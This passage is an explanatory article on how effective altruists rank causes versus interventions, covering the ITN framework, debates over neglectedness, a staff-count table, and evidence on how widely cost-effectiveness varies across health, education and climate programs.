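# Cause-level versus intervention-level prioritization in effective altruism

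## What does it mean to rank causes or interventions?

Effective altruism is a social movement and research project whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. When they give to charity, run foundations or choose careers, they rank their options, sometimes comparing broad problems, such as malaria or the treatment of farm animals, and sometimes comparing particular projects. They disagree about how much effort each kind of ranking deserves and which should come first.

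A donor with $100,000 can start by ranking causes or by ranking interventions. Suppose she starts with causes. In *Effective Altruism*, a short introduction, William MacAskill, one of the movement's leaders, lists three she might consider: global health, the welfare of farm animals, and existential risks, meaning events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. One such risk is an artificial general intelligence whose goals conflict with ours. She asks how large each problem is, how much progress money can buy, and who already funds work on it. If risks from AI rank highest, she reads about AI safety groups and gives to the best one she finds, without evaluating global health charities such as those that distribute bednets.

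Or she can compare three projects from the start. Her money would buy about 20,000 antimalarial bednets at MacAskill's figure of about $5 each. It could instead fund activists who press supermarkets and fast food chains to drop eggs from caged hens, or a grant to an AI safety researcher. She then has to estimate things she could put off under the first method: how many deaths 20,000 nets prevent, how a hen's year outside a cage compares with a year of a child's life, and by how much, if at all, one grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe. This is harder, but she might find an excellent egg campaign in a cause she would otherwise have ruled out.

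### Causes, interventions and the next dollar

In effective altruism, a cause (also called a "problem" or "cause area") is a broad problem that many projects could address, and an intervention is a specific way of working on one. For example, malaria is a cause, and distributing bednets is an intervention. In *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, the philosopher Michael Plant suggests reading the two words as "problem" and "solution". Causes can be any size, and one can contain another, as global health contains malaria. They can also overlap, as when a pandemic prevention project serves both global health and the reduction of existential risk.

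Whether a donor is ranking causes or interventions, she wants to know their marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the good done by the next dollar or hour rather than the average good done by those already spent. Even if a vaccination program has an excellent record, another $100,000 may do little good because nearly every child the program can reach is already vaccinated.

In 2025 researchers at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, sorted the work of ranking into three types:

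- Cause prioritization ranks causes against each other.
- Within-cause prioritization ranks interventions inside one cause, for instance bednets against preventive malaria drugs.
- Cross-cause prioritization ranks interventions from different causes on one scale.

The donor who began with problems did cause prioritization and then within-cause prioritization. When she compared the nets with the eggs and the AI grant, she was doing cross-cause prioritization. The researchers use "ranking" to mean both the order of the options and how far apart they are, since the order alone doesn't show whether the runner-up is nearly as good as the winner or a hundred times worse.

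### The ITN framework

Most people who rank causes in effective altruism use some version of the ITN framework, which scores a cause on importance, tractability and neglectedness. (Many authors say "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability.) The framework began as a checklist, which Plant traces to a 2014 post by Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project. That grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, still uses the three factors as rough proxies for cost-effectiveness.

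Coefficient Giving (2025) presents lead poisoning as a cause that did well on importance, neglectedness and tractability. About a million deaths a year are attributable to lead, a toll similar to that of malaria or tuberculosis. Before the organization started a dedicated fund in 2024, philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on the problem. The problem also looked tractable. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the country's food safety authority acted, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%.

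A checklist works well when one cause scores highest on every factor, but none of MacAskill's three causes does. He recommends global health chiefly for its solvability, citing randomized trials and the eradication of smallpox, which saved over 60 million lives. He includes farm animal welfare because it is neglected. Farmers raise and kill 60 billion animals a year for food, while American donors give only a few tens of millions of dollars to groups that try to improve those animals' lives. He includes existential risk because of its scale. Without a rate of exchange between the factors, a donor can't rank the three causes.

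The quantitative version supplies one. Cotton-Barratt (2016), then a researcher at Oxford, put it forward in a talk. The careers advice organization 80,000 Hours drew on his work when it rewrote its own framework in 2017, replacing a qualitative score for solvability with the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. MacAskill gave the definitions in a 2018 handbook chapter, which Plant quotes. Each factor becomes a ratio:

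- Scale is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved.
- Solvability is the percentage points of the problem solved per one percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar represents.

Multiplied together, they give:

(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

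Multiplying the three factors leaves marginal cost-effectiveness, because "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. Cotton-Barratt called the factorization mathematically trivial but argued that it is useful in practice because the three factors are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. Plant objects that nobody can assign values to the factors without some intervention in mind.

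Suppose, for example, that solving a problem completely would be worth 10 million years of healthy life, that the world spends $100 million on it, and that doubling this budget would solve 5% of it. Scale is then 100,000 healthy years per percentage point of the problem solved. If returns are constant over small changes, solvability is 0.05 percentage points for each 1% increase in funding. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase, so it solves 0.05% of the problem and adds 5,000 healthy years, at $200 each.

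80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* does the same calculation with points. Every two points represent a factor of ten, so users can add scores instead of multiplying. If the benefit and budget above are yearly figures, the invented problem scores 10 for scale, 6 for neglectedness and about 5.4 for solvability, for a total of 21.4. The published conversion table translates that total into roughly 500 healthy years per extra worker per year. This matches the earlier figure of $200 per healthy year if a worker costs $100,000. The neglectedness table implies that rate, since it gives $100 million of spending and 1,000 full-time staff the same score.

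80,000 Hours acknowledges that its scores for comparing problems are less precise than they look. Its staff treat a gap of up to three points, or a factor of about thirty, as a close call. They are reasonably confident that one problem ranks above another only when the gap is at least four points, a factor of a hundred. The raw scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but the staff don't believe the differences are that large.

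### Why neglectedness matters

The reasons for including scale and solvability in the formula are obvious. Including neglectedness needs an argument, because a problem does not become worse or easier to solve just because other people ignore it.

The argument for considering neglectedness is that each extra dollar tends to do less good than the one before, because people take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt compares this to a gold field where the first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground and later ones need shovels, then heavy machinery. One of his examples is mass vaccination, which he thought was probably the best buy in global health until the Gates Foundation funded much of it. Another is books on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), where the first matters a good deal more than the hundred-and-first. To know what the next dollar will do, a donor has to know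 how far returns have already diminished. Plant notes that if returns were constant, donors would need to know only the size of the problem and the cost of solving a given share of it, and neglectedness would be irrelevant.

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. 80,000 Hours thinks logarithmic returns are the most likely pattern for whole problem areas. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of the budget produces the same amount of progress, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion achieves only as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The next dollar achieves a tenth as much in a cause with ten times the money.

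If the invented example follows that curve, the cost of a healthy year rises with spending instead of staying at $200. The first extra million dollars buys about 7,200 healthy years, at $139 each, and the hundredth million buys about 3,600, at $277 each. The $200 figure is the average over the whole doubling. If the problem had started with a budget of $1 billion, with everything else the same, the average would have been $2,000.

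Cotton-Barratt separates the question of how much the world as a whole should spend on a problem from the question of how much good a little more money would do, given what others already spend. Climate change may rank very high on the first. The second is the one that matters to an individual or a small foundation, and ranking problems by it is how effective altruists arrive at claims that sound perverse, such as that climate change is not a high priority.

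Neglect can also be a bad sign. 80,000 Hours estimates that ageing underlies almost two thirds of global ill health, yet only a few research institutes work on its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. The formula also fails for a problem nobody works on. *Against neglectedness* points out that any progress on such a problem requires an infinite percentage increase in resources, so solvability has no defined value. In practice, 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million already goes to any problem, unless a thorough search has shown otherwise.

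### Who ranks what

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, started in 2007 without a fixed cause. Karnofsky (2012), in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, recalls that he and his colleagues invited applications from a wide variety of nonprofits and asked only that their impact be proven, cost-effective, and scalable. They found that the best evidence was about interventions, such as insecticide-treated nets, more than about the charities delivering them. The interventions with strong evidence were concentrated in global health and nutrition, and so were GiveWell's top charities.

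Rethink Priorities describes this early period as a search for the best interventions within causes that people had already picked. One reader replied that GiveWell did choose a cause, settling on global poverty, perhaps too quickly, after finding standard charitable areas such as education unpromising. The reply fits Karnofsky's account better, because GiveWell arrived at a cause by comparing interventions across sectors.

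In 2011 GiveWell started a second line of research, GiveWell Labs, with $1 million in committed funding and a quarter of its research time. In *Why GiveWell Labs?*, Karnofsky (2011) described it as open to any giving opportunity in any sector. He argued that newcomers to giving cannot tell where the best opportunities lie, so it is dangerous for them to guess at a sector and stick with it. He conceded that considering every sector makes it harder to apply principles consistently and build expertise, and he expected the team to gradually favour sectors that proved promising. By 2012 he was urging funders to choose their causes carefully.

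The project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has been independent since June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and has directed over $5 billion in grants since 2014. Its staff now start by comparing causes on the three ITN factors, commit to some, and then look for the most cost-effective grants within them.

80,000 Hours spent years ranking problems for people choosing careers, and in 2025 announced that it would focus on AI. The Global Priorities Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025, studied questions that all such rankings depend on, including the ethics of the long-term future and how to decide under moral uncertainty.

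Rethink Priorities has tried to measure how the movement divides its effort among the three types. Its researchers counted staff at ten organizations from public web pages, checked with several of the organizations, and assigned people's time to each type. The figures are full-time equivalents, mostly as of March 2025.

| Organization | Field | Within-cause | Cause | Cross-cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
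| Open Philanthropy | Grantmaking | 59 | 1.5 | 0 |
| GiveWell | Global health charities | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| GovAI | AI governance research | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Rethink Priorities | Research across causes | 30.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | Animal charities | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| EA Funds | Grantmaking | 7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 80,000 Hours | Careers advice | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advice to donors | 5 | 0.05 | 0 |
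| Global Priorities Institute | Academic research | 4.2 | 15.8 | 0.6 |
| Ambitious Impact | Founding new charities | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Share of total | | 89% | 9% | 2% |

The researchers call these estimates rough, and several rest on judgment calls. The 59 people at Open Philanthropy include about 45 whose main job is making grants. GovAI's figure includes all its research staff and fellows, though much AI governance research involves no ranking. At 80,000 Hours, the researchers first counted three people's worth of work as cause prioritization, then moved all five posts to the within-cause column because of the organization's turn to AI. The split also depends on how broadly causes are defined. With only three broad causes, most comparisons will fall within one of them.

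None of this is likely to overturn the main finding, that very few people compare interventions across causes for a living. Most of those few work at Rethink Priorities itself, which gives its researchers a stake in calling the work neglected but also puts them in a good position to know whether it is. The total in the cause column is less secure, because the Global Priorities Institute, which supplied about four fifths of it, closed a few months after the count. Without its row, and with the others unchanged, the within-cause share rises to about 96%.

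## Can a cause be ranked without judging the interventions in it?

Rethink Priorities treated ranking causes and ranking interventions as separate kinds of work. In *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, a chapter of his 2019 Oxford thesis, *Doing Good Badly?*, Michael Plant argues that they are mostly the same. He reasons that anyone who wants to solve a problem must eventually use a particular solution, so it is hard to see how a donor could know that one problem deserves her money more than another before she has looked at the solutions.

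### Screening out whole problems

Plant argues that someone can reject a whole problem if she knows something about all its solutions. She may know that none of them would work. His example is gun control in the United States, where every solution seems to require political reform and the opposition is so strong that he finds it hard to imagine any attempt succeeding. She may know that others will solve the problem whatever she does, as when a child falls into a shallow pond and someone else is already wading in. Or the problem may be so small that even a complete solution would achieve little, which could be true of saving a rare species of beetle. These examples fail on solvability, neglectedness and scale respectively, and one such failure is enough to reject a problem. Plant compares this to choosing a holiday, where a traveller can rule out an expensive country without comparing its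 towns.

Some of these rejections are safer than others. The size of the beetle problem limits what any project could achieve, including projects nobody has thought of yet. Rejecting gun control relies on a political forecast, which could be wrong if there is a measure the donor has never heard of. Plant also mentions people who avoid climate change because so many others work on it, but many people can work on a problem and still neglect some of its solutions.

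### Ranking the problems that remain

Once the donor has screened out the hopeless problems, she needs numbers for the scale, solvability and neglectedness of the rest. Plant doubts that she can get them without thinking about solutions. To say how much of a problem a 1% larger budget would solve, she must have some idea of what the money would buy. Since she wants to do the most good, she should imagine it buying the best solution she knows of, rather than a typical one. But then she is estimating the cost-effectiveness of a particular solution, which is intervention evaluation. Plant adds that it would be very strange if her estimate for extra money spent on a problem differed from her estimate for the best solution to it.

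On this account, "poverty is a higher priority than climate change" is shorthand for the claim that the best solutions we know of for poverty are more cost-effective than those for climate change. Plant tests this reading on a question from the philosopher Peter Singer about poverty and opera houses. Some ways of doing good through opera houses may well be more cost-effective than some poverty programs, but it would be odd to conclude that opera houses are the higher priority.

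A defender of the usual method might say that people rank causes in their heads and evaluate interventions on paper. Plant grants the difference but finds it flimsy, because the same comparison would change its name as soon as someone took out a calculator. He suggests describing the method as three steps:

1. Screen out problems whose solutions are all clearly cost-ineffective, using scale, solvability or neglectedness alone.
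2. Judge intuitively how cost-effective the most promising solutions to each remaining problem are, combining the three factors.
3. Make explicit, numerical estimates for particular solutions.

Plant calls this a modest revision, but it exposes a weakness. If a ranking of causes is only as good as the solutions its makers had in mind, then anyone who overlooks a good solution will put the cause too low, and the method makes that error hard to correct. Plant compares causes to buckets. Effective altruists look for the best item in each bucket, throw away the buckets that seem to hold nothing valuable, and search further only in the ones they keep. He thinks this may partly explain why they overlooked mental health. (He went on to found the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to make people happier, so he has a stake in the example.)

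His alternative, "cause mapping", has people search each bucket more thoroughly. For mental illness, for example, they list ways of changing how people feel, such as therapy, drugs or better living conditions. They then list the obstacles to each, such as missing research, lack of money or the law, and look for a solution to every combination.

Assessing solutions takes time, and nobody can do it for every problem. Plant admits that if ranking causes is just a way of assessing solutions, it is unclear how to pick which solutions to assess first.

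Plant quotes Dickens (2016) as an opponent because *Evaluation frameworks* says the ITN framework "assesses problems, not solutions". Dickens reasoned that a cause covers so many possible projects that it may have no meaningful marginal impact of its own, but that the framework's three factors still give a sense of whether to expect strong interventions in it. This is a claim about solutions nobody has evaluated yet, and Plant's argument doesn't rule it out. Someone who has studied no projects can reasonably bet that a huge problem with $1 million of funding has better opportunities than a small one with $1 billion. She has then ranked the two causes without judging any intervention, though only as places to search.

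The two men agree that direct estimates should come next. Dickens thought people should use ITN for a rough overview and switch once they know enough to make such estimates. When he chose where to donate in 2015, he compared strong interventions from several causes. He gave to Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising group, after estimating its past impact, the strength of the evidence, and how much further donations would achieve compared with earlier ones.

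### Halstead's case for direct estimates

John Halstead reached a similar conclusion from the formula itself in *The ITN framework, cost-effectiveness, and cause prioritisation*, published on the EA Forum in October 2019. He observed that people use the framework because they don't know how cost-effective a cause is. But in 80,000 Hours' version, the three factors multiply to give good done per dollar, so anyone who can fill them in already knows the cost-effectiveness and has no need to calculate the factors separately. Defining tractability more loosely, as how much of a problem a given sum would solve, doesn't help, because scale and tractability would then give the answer without neglectedness.

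Halstead therefore wanted people to estimate cost-effectiveness directly wherever they could. This can save work, because a direct estimate may not require knowing the total size of a problem or the total spending on it. He took an example from Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. Britain's National Health Service will spend up to £20,000 (then about $25,000) to add one year of healthy life. GiveWell estimated at the time that bednets could save a child's life for about $7,500. A donor can act on these two prices without measuring neglect, even though neglect helps explain the gap between them.

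He also used the economist Lant Pritchett's argument for funding research on economic growth instead of direct aid. Pritchett supposed that a "graduation" program, a package of help for very poor households, returns $1,720 for every $1,000 spent. He estimated that employing the world's economists, 40,000 people earning $150,000 a year, would cost $300 billion over fifty years. He also estimated that China's change of economic strategy produced $14 trillion of extra output. If fifty years of economics raised the chance of that change by only four percentage points, the work was worth $560 billion, or about $1,870 for every $1,000 spent.

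Halstead's most striking example is asteroid defence. Halstead reports that Jason Matheny found a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids would save lives for $2.50 each. Almost nothing in global health is that cost-effective. Halstead added that most experts on long-term risks think work on AI, biosecurity and nuclear security is even more cost-effective, so a donor who trusts them could rank those causes above global health too.

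None of these arguments includes a neglectedness score, but the last two need the information it would provide. Pritchett's figure is an average over everything economists did in fifty years, so it doesn't show what the next economist would add. Matheny's figure is for a whole system, so it would mislead a donor if governments had already paid for the most useful telescopes. As Plant notes, working out the counterfactual impact of a solution requires considering the resources others will put in anyway.

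Halstead wanted to keep some form of ITN, and described a version from the research team at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. It defines tractability as the share of a problem that an extra unit of resources would solve, and treats neglectedness as one of several things that affect it. Researchers begin by dividing each problem's importance by the resources it already receives, which puts huge, neglected problems at the top. They then judge whether the other influences on tractability, such as political opposition, economic incentives and the need for coordination, are enough to change the order. Nuclear power, for instance, gets far less attention than renewable energy but is arguably less popular at any level of funding.

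This procedure yields no total score and often no clear winner. Halstead recommended it for cases where nobody has even a rough idea of what extra money would do, or where one problem beats another on all three factors. He thought a choice between global poverty and climate change, which could redirect tens of millions of dollars, deserved closer analysis. Researchers would have to ask whether to promote health or growth, how much damage carbon emissions do, and whether any nonprofit can affect energy innovation.

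### What the separate factors are good for

Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours defended ITN in 2016 as an alternative for when cost-effectiveness calculations are impractical. When data are scarce, he argued, researchers learn faster by scoring several factors than by trying to build one persuasive estimate, and a major error in one part of the research does less damage. Plant responds that this defends only the older checklist, because the newer formula is itself a cost-effectiveness calculation and so can't be an alternative to one.

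Wiblin also warned that people using the checklist can count neglect three times. A neglected problem scores well on neglectedness, on importance because it remains serious, and on tractability because nobody has tried the best approaches. To avoid this, he suggested comparing a problem's importance and tractability with those of equally neglected problems.

Like Cotton-Barratt, a commenter on Halstead's post defended the formula by arguing that its parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The commenter would have had trouble estimating how much good $1,000 would do in technical AI safety, or checking the answer, but felt somewhat more confident about each of the three factors. Plant replied that it is no easier to work out how much of a problem 10% more spending would solve than how much a sum in dollars would.

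He is right about solvability, which the commenter also thought was the hardest of the three to estimate. But separating the other two factors helps people who reach different totals for AI safety see whether they disagree about the size of the problem, the current budget, or what money can achieve.

### The best project or the average one

Plant's view that the best solutions determine a cause's rank suits a donor choosing one project better than a movement directing many people. Suppose causes A and B each contain ten projects, and each project has room for $1 million or ten people working for a year. The invented figures below are healthy years of life gained per project.

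| | Best project | Each of the other nine | Average | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause A | 8,000 | 6,000 | 6,200 | 62,000 |
| Cause B | 20,000 | 1,000 | 2,900 | 29,000 |

A donor with $1 million who can tell which projects are best should give it to the best one in B. That project would produce 20,000 healthy years, compared with 8,000 from the best project in A. The nine weak projects in B don't affect her choice.

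Suppose the leaders of a movement have 100 people to place. Sending everyone to A gains 62,000 healthy years, while sending everyone to B gains 29,000, because B's best project has room for only ten people. The average also matters if the leaders can recommend a cause but not a job, and recruits take whatever jobs fit their skills. A funder who must commit to one cause should choose B if the budget is $3 million or less and A if it is $4 million or more.

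The best plan for the 100 people puts ten on the best project in B and ninety on the nine best in A, for a total of 76,000 healthy years. To find this plan, someone has to compare interventions across causes and know that B's best project exists. A researcher who examines three of B's projects at random has a 70% chance of missing it. She would then see only projects worth 1,000 healthy years each, and would probably dismiss B.

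### Where one cause ends and another begins

B's supporters could also win the argument by redrawing B's boundary. If they called the best project in B a cause of its own, that cause would have an average of 20,000 and rank first, even though the project itself hadn't changed.

Plant used an extreme case of this against Halstead's revised framework. Suppose helping any poor person is equally cost-effective, and one of them receives no aid. Helping that person is now a "cause" with no funding, so dividing its importance by its resources gives an infinite score, even though it does exactly as much good as helping a neighbour. Halstead called this an edge case and said that comparing malaria with diabetes still makes sense. That comparison does make sense, but a problem's neglectedness still depends on how broadly people define the problem.

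The more practical worry is that a crowded cause can contain a neglected solution. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (Linsefors and Ace, 2023) gives the example of nuclear war. Hundreds of millions of dollars a year go towards preventing it, but only a small fraction supports work on surviving the nuclear winter that might follow, such as the nonprofit ALLFED's research on producing food without sunlight. Linsefors and Ace would rather measure the neglectedness of solutions than of problems, though they concede that solutions are more numerous and harder to list. A commenter who works in biotech added that there may be a good reason why nobody in a crowded field is pursuing a particular solution. *ITN 201*, a 2025 forum post, adds that people should also be careful when scoring approaches such as vaccines, because an approach may be able to address only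 a small part of the problem.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied to Linsefors and Ace that causes are just clusters of solutions, grouped in whatever way helps people plan. He listed increasingly narrow categories, from international development to global health, malaria, bednets and bednets in a particular village, and said people can draw the line between problem and solution at different points. His organization uses broad causes because someone can usefully aim a career at one for 10 or 20 years, while the best solutions will probably change in that time. Grantmakers group projects by what is useful for their staff to specialize in.

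Two years later, on 5 March 2025, Trevor Levin wrote in *tlevin's Quick takes*, with deliberate exaggeration, that the concept of neglectedness "has been a disaster for EA". He said he often heard people dismiss an idea as "not neglected" without checking whether they could improve on the existing work. He noted that the world spends more than $2 trillion on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy's science program had supported work on protein design that won a Nobel Prize. He proposed dropping neglectedness and looking directly at importance and tractability at the current margin.

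Several replies were about how broadly to define a field. Dickens objected that "scientific research" is far too broad a category, and that by the same logic, the large sums given to animal shelters would mean shrimp welfare isn't neglected. Karthik Tadepalli pointed out that every neglected field is part of a larger one that isn't neglected, so Levin's examples prove little. He thought the heuristic was useful for finding the narrow area that other funders have missed. If many other funders had been eager to pay for opinion polls on AI safety, the polls would have happened without effective altruists' money. Levin accepted that it matters whether someone else will solve the problem.

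Neglectedness can mislead even when everyone agrees on the boundaries of a cause. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?*, a 2018 post, argues that diminishing returns don't guarantee a higher marginal impact in neglected causes. Returns can fall in every cause and still be highest in a crowded one that started with much higher returns. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Saulius Šimčikas (2020) describes the difficulties facing the first people to work on a cause, who have to build up knowledge from scratch, hire beginners, and persuade people to care about a problem they have never heard of. Returns may then rise before they fall. MacAskill and two colleagues have since proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", meaning how existing work affects the value of additional work. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework* page, leverage also covers problems with constant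 or increasing returns.

David Moss of Rethink Priorities answered Levin by distinguishing broad causes from specific actions. People comparing whole causes often don't know what they would fund, so they need to ask whether a cause such as malaria already has all the resources it needs. Someone deciding whether to buy more bed nets can ask whether others will supply them anyway, and in doing so already takes neglect into account.

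Rethink Priorities' researchers made a similar argument when a reader objected that their staff count depends on how finely they divide causes. They agreed that if every cause were as narrow as malaria nets in Uganda, the distinction between causes and interventions would collapse. Otherwise, they see the distinction as one of degree. Researchers can do a meaningful cost-effectiveness analysis of a particular animal intervention but not of "animals" as a whole, and the narrower a cause gets, the more they can rely on data about specific projects. Rethink Priorities' researchers suspected that the projects within many narrower causes would still be too varied for this, so those causes would have to be judged mainly by their general features.

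## Does the choice of cause matter more than the choice of intervention?

Karnofsky thought the choice of cause probably mattered more. In a 2012 post, now on the Open Philanthropy site, he wrote that at most large foundations the founder or president picked program areas "from the heart", and the staff then consulted experts, drew up a strategy and looked for good grantees. His working hypothesis was that foundations had the most room to improve in how they picked causes, and he guessed that this choice explained most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do.

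His successors state the claim without his qualification. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* calls the choice of causes the most important decision a philanthropist makes. It notes, as one example, that cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but attracts about 100 times as much research funding. This disparity is a reason to expect better opportunities in tuberculosis research, though it doesn't measure them.

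### Practical reasons to start with causes

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a funder's causes determine whom it hires, who its peers are and which organizations it considers. He compares a funder's programs to the streetlight under which it looks for its keys. Coefficient Giving hires a specialist to lead each fund and commits to the field for several years, and it will delay entering a field if it can't find the right person. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours pointed out that people planning careers also need a lasting target.

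Ranking causes first also saves work. If there are ten causes with fifty projects each, a donor who picks a cause and then compares the projects within it makes 60 assessments instead of 500. Rethink Priorities' researchers add that people who go straight to projects tend to list the ones they already know. Such a person might compare every treatment for tropical diseases and never think of AI.

These are good reasons to choose a cause early and carefully, but they would hold even if causes differed very little, so they don't support Karnofsky's guess about how much causes differ.

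### How much interventions differ

The best-known evidence in effective altruism that cost-effectiveness varies comes from a single cause. In 2013 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examined data from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 World Bank volume that compared about 100 health interventions. The best were around 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and around 50 times as cost-effective as the median. If someone picked two at random, the better one would on average be 100 times as cost-effective as the other.

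Ten years later Todd checked whether the pattern held elsewhere. For 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?*, he collected every dataset he could find and compared the top 2.5% of interventions with the median and the mean. The health data count disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to the loss of one year of healthy life. These are six of his datasets:

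| Field | Unit | Median | Mean | Top 2.5% | Top ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, poor countries (2006) | DALYs averted per $1,000 | 5 | 23 | 250 | 11 |
| Public health, UK | Healthy years per £1,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 15 |
| US social programs | Benefits ÷ costs | 5 | 22 | 360 | 16 |
| Education, poorer countries | Adjusted school years per $100 | 0.64 | 7.1 | 140 | 20 |
| Climate policy | Tonnes of CO2 avoided per $1,000 | 10 | 23 | 180 | 8 |
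| Education, UK | Months of schooling per £100 | 3.75 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 2.2 |

The figures for US programs and climate policy leave out interventions that did net harm, as 19% of the US programs did. The climate data cover only about 20 policies, so the "top 2.5%" of them is less than one policy.

Todd prefers to compare the best interventions with the mean, because the mean is what a donor can expect if she picks at random. In the larger datasets, the top 2.5% were around 8 to 20 times better than the mean. UK education is an exception, perhaps because most of its figures come from analyses that pool many studies and so contain less error.

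### Why the best interventions look better than they are

Todd doesn't think donors can do 8 to 20 times better than average by following such data. He gives the example of 1,000 people who each buy a lottery ticket. The payoffs differ enormously after the draw, even though every ticket was worth the same beforehand. Some interventions may likewise have succeeded by luck.

Errors in the estimates create a similar problem. Interventions at the top of a list may be very good, but they have usually been overestimated too. When researchers measure them again, the results tend to be closer to average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The size of the correction depends on how noisy the estimates are. The researcher Greg Lewis calculated that if estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, the top interventions are about half as good as they look. Todd repeated the calculation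 with a correlation of 0.5 and got a fiftyfold reduction.

Dickens (2025), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, tested how such errors change the shape of the distribution. He fitted 93 health interventions from a later edition of the World Bank volume to a power law, a curve on which a few interventions do far more good than the rest. The power law fitted well, with an exponent of 1.11 (lower exponents mean more extreme outliers), although a lognormal, another heavy-tailed curve, also fitted. He then simulated interventions with known values and added errors. Errors of around 50% barely changed the exponent, but errors of around 100% made a true exponent of 1.8 appear to be 1.11. In an exact power law, the top 2.5% of interventions average about 28 times the mean with an exponent of 1.11 and about 8 times with an exponent of 1.8.

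Todd used bednets as a test. In the 2006 data, they averted 90 DALYs per $1,000. By 2022, GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, could save a life for just under $5,000 in some countries. If saving a life averts 30 DALYs, that is about 6 DALYs per $1,000, or one-fifteenth of the earlier figure. Todd thinks the drop came partly from donors using up some of the best opportunities, but mostly from errors in the original figure.

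This shows that the old estimate was far too high, but it is weaker evidence about the ratio of the best to the mean because, as Todd notes, nobody has rechecked the average intervention with the same care. If every estimate fell fifteenfold, the ratio of nets to the mean would stay the same, but if only the estimate for nets fell, it would drop below the old mean of 23.

Deworming was another top performer in 2006. According to a comment on Dickens's post, GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind one of the estimates in 2011 and found five errors. Correcting them raised that estimate from $3.41 to $326.43 per DALY averted. In GiveWell's 2022 model, deworming was still about as cost-effective as nets, mainly because of a small chance that it greatly raises children's later incomes, a benefit that DALYs don't count.

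Other considerations suggest that the true spread is wider than the data show. Malaria kills people at about 50 times the rate in Burkina Faso as in India, so the effect of handing out nets depends heavily on where a charity does it. Trials also rarely cover research or lobbying, which have produced some of philanthropy's greatest successes. Weighing all this, Todd guessed that the top measurable interventions are 3 to 10 times better than the mean. When he included interventions that nobody can measure in advance, he put the best at about 10 times the mean, and perhaps as much as 100.

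### How much causes differ

Todd concluded that choosing a cause matters more, because causes often differ a hundredfold or thousandfold even after such corrections. The gaps between causes in his own data are smaller. The mean health intervention in poor countries is about 25 times as cost-effective as the mean one in the UK. This is still strong support for the choice of cause, since a randomly chosen intervention in poor countries does better than the top 2.5% in the UK. Among US programs, education is only about four times as cost-effective as criminal justice, while the top education programs are six times as cost-effective as the education mean.

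Even a 25-fold gap may not amount to "the bulk of the variation". Todd reports the spread of each dataset on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a factor of ten. The standard deviation is 0.96 for health in poor countries and 1.13 for the UK, and the medians differ by a factor of 38, or about 1.6 units. If half of all projects came from each group, the gap between the groups would account for about 36% of the variance. The medians would have to differ by a factor of about 125 for the gap to account for half. But errors in the estimates inflate the spread inside each group. Variance also gives the difference between useless and mediocre projects as much weight as the difference between good and excellent ones, although the second difference matters more to a donor looking for the best.

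The larger figures come from multiplying scores for whole problems. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* argues that some problems are over 100 times bigger than others and some over 100 times more neglected. The biggest problems often seem to be the most neglected too, so multiplying the two gives the 10,000-fold gap, which the organization's staff cut to about 1,000 on judgment. The article also suggests that moving from a typical social issue in a rich country to global poverty multiplies impact by 10 to 100, and that moving from global poverty to existential risk multiplies it by another 10 to 100. The 25-fold gap in health supports the first step. The second depends on the value of future generations and on how much anyone can reduce the risk, neither of which Todd's datasets measure.

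Brian Tomasik's *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness* (2014) gives reasons to doubt very large gaps of any kind. A charity that does 1,000 times as much good as another on its main outcome is unlikely to be as far ahead in its effects on research, training or public attitudes. In his invented example, adding three such side effects reduces the ratio from 1,000 to 147. Supporters also move between causes. If 5% of the people who join one cause go on to a more important one, recruiting for the first is worth about 5% as much as recruiting for the second, which limits the gap to about twentyfold. Tomasik admits that people may also move in the other direction.

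He suspected that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and by less than about five times within a field. These are guesses, but they show that someone can reject claims of thousandfold differences and still think the choice of cause matters more than the choice of intervention.

### Advocacy and other multipliers

When Todd summarized his review on the EA Forum, a commenter objected that it understated how much interventions differ, because funders seldom choose between direct actions like those in the datasets. In climate, for example, they can instead fund advocacy, and choose to target policies that speed up technological change, so that each choice multiplies the effect of the other.

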